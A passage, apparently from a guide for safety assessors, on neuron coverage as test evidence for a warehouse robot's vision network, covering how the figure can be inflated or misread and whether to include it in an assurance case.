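| Version 8 is safer than version 7 because its coverage is higher | Unsupported | Retraining changes the neurons and their thresholds, and neither figure measures safety |

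Coverage supports only modest claims, but an assessor can check them, and they can help justify confidence in other tests. For example, a low error rate on a reasonably varied suite is stronger evidence than the same error rate on 200 scenes filmed 12 times each.

### How the figure can mislead

**A threshold chosen after the results.** If the team in the example sets each threshold at the value the neuron exceeds on one training photo in 100, it can expect practically 100% coverage from 2,400 photos. At one in 10,000, it can expect 21.3%. Each of these thresholds is defensible, so a team that tries several and reports the best can get almost any figure without saying anything false. An assessor can ask:

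- When did the team fix the threshold, and does a dated record show this?
- What is the coverage at a much lower and a much higher threshold?
- What does a random set of the same size score at each of them?

**Generated images that the camera could never take.** Suppose that the team adds 500 images from a program that searches for inputs to activate the 48 uncovered neurons. The program succeeds with 40 of them, and coverage rises to 472 of 480, or 98.3%. If the images show aisles covered in coloured static, the robot is no better tested than before. This risk is real, since Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising coverage on purpose usually went with less natural images. Realistic generated images can still be useful, for example to show fog that is rare at the site. The assessor's questions here concern where the coverage comes from:

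- What is the coverage without the generated images?
- Who judged whether the images were realistic, and did they know which ones raised coverage?
- Does each image have a correct answer, and did the model give it?
- Which condition on the list of operating conditions does each group of images represent?

**One total that hides an untested layer.** The 6-filter layer described earlier has 4,704 neurons if each position counts as one. Suppose that a network has this layer and a later one with 84 neurons, and that the tests cover every neuron in the first and none in the second. Total coverage is 4,704 ÷ 4,788, or 98.2%. The average of the two layers' percentages is only 50%, and the later layer is closer to the model's decision. Teams can also hide a layer by leaving it out, as happened when DeepXplore's figure of 100% excluded the fully connected layers. An assessor should therefore ask for:

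- the number of covered neurons and the total number for every layer
- a list of the layers left out, with the reason for each
- the definition of a neuron in each type of layer

A team can also inflate coverage by removing uncovered neurons from the count. If it declares 40 of its 48 uncovered neurons unreachable, coverage rises from 90.0% (432 of 480) to 98.2% (432 of 440) with no new tests. Certification engineers who exclude code have to show that it can't run. An assessor can hold neurons to the same standard by asking for a proof, such as the limit calculated for h4, because a neuron that no test has activated so far may still be reachable. The assessor can also ask for the coverage figure with all neurons included.

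### Whether to include coverage at all

The best reasons to keep coverage are its low cost and the gaps it can expose. Guo and colleagues note that large sets of correctly labelled test data are expensive. Coverage needs no labels, and a team that already records activations can calculate it with little extra effort. The team may learn that its suite is full of near copies, or that a group of neurons points to a condition missing from the suite. The calculation is also repeatable, so an assessor with the file and the data can check it without trusting the supplier's judgement. ISO's 2020 guidelines include coverage, which gives supplier and assessor a shared vocabulary, even if the definitions need work.

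There are also good reasons to leave coverage out of the assurance evidence. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* cites several studies that question whether coverage is useful for guiding tests, and notes that coverage criteria require access to a model's internals or training data. A team that buys its model from a supplier may have neither. The time spent choosing thresholds and layers could instead go into labelling more photos, and a labelled photo of a wet floor can reveal an error directly.

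The name "coverage" can also mislead. An assessor from aviation who sees "98% coverage" may assume that engineers explained and resolved the missing 2%, as they would for code. Once a contract or review sets a target percentage, the team also has a reason to raise the figure in ways that don't improve the tests. Stating the measure's limits in the record helps prevent the misreading but does little about this incentive.

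Coverage seems worth keeping only if the team can investigate the uncovered neurons and report what it found. It should come after the test results for each operating condition, the robustness tests and the comparison of the trained and deployed models. The team can check whether it relies too much on coverage by deleting the figure from the assurance case and rereading the argument. If the argument for the system's safety no longer holds, the team was using coverage to show something it can't. The figure was reasonable supporting evidence if the argument still holds but the reader knows less about how varied the tests were.
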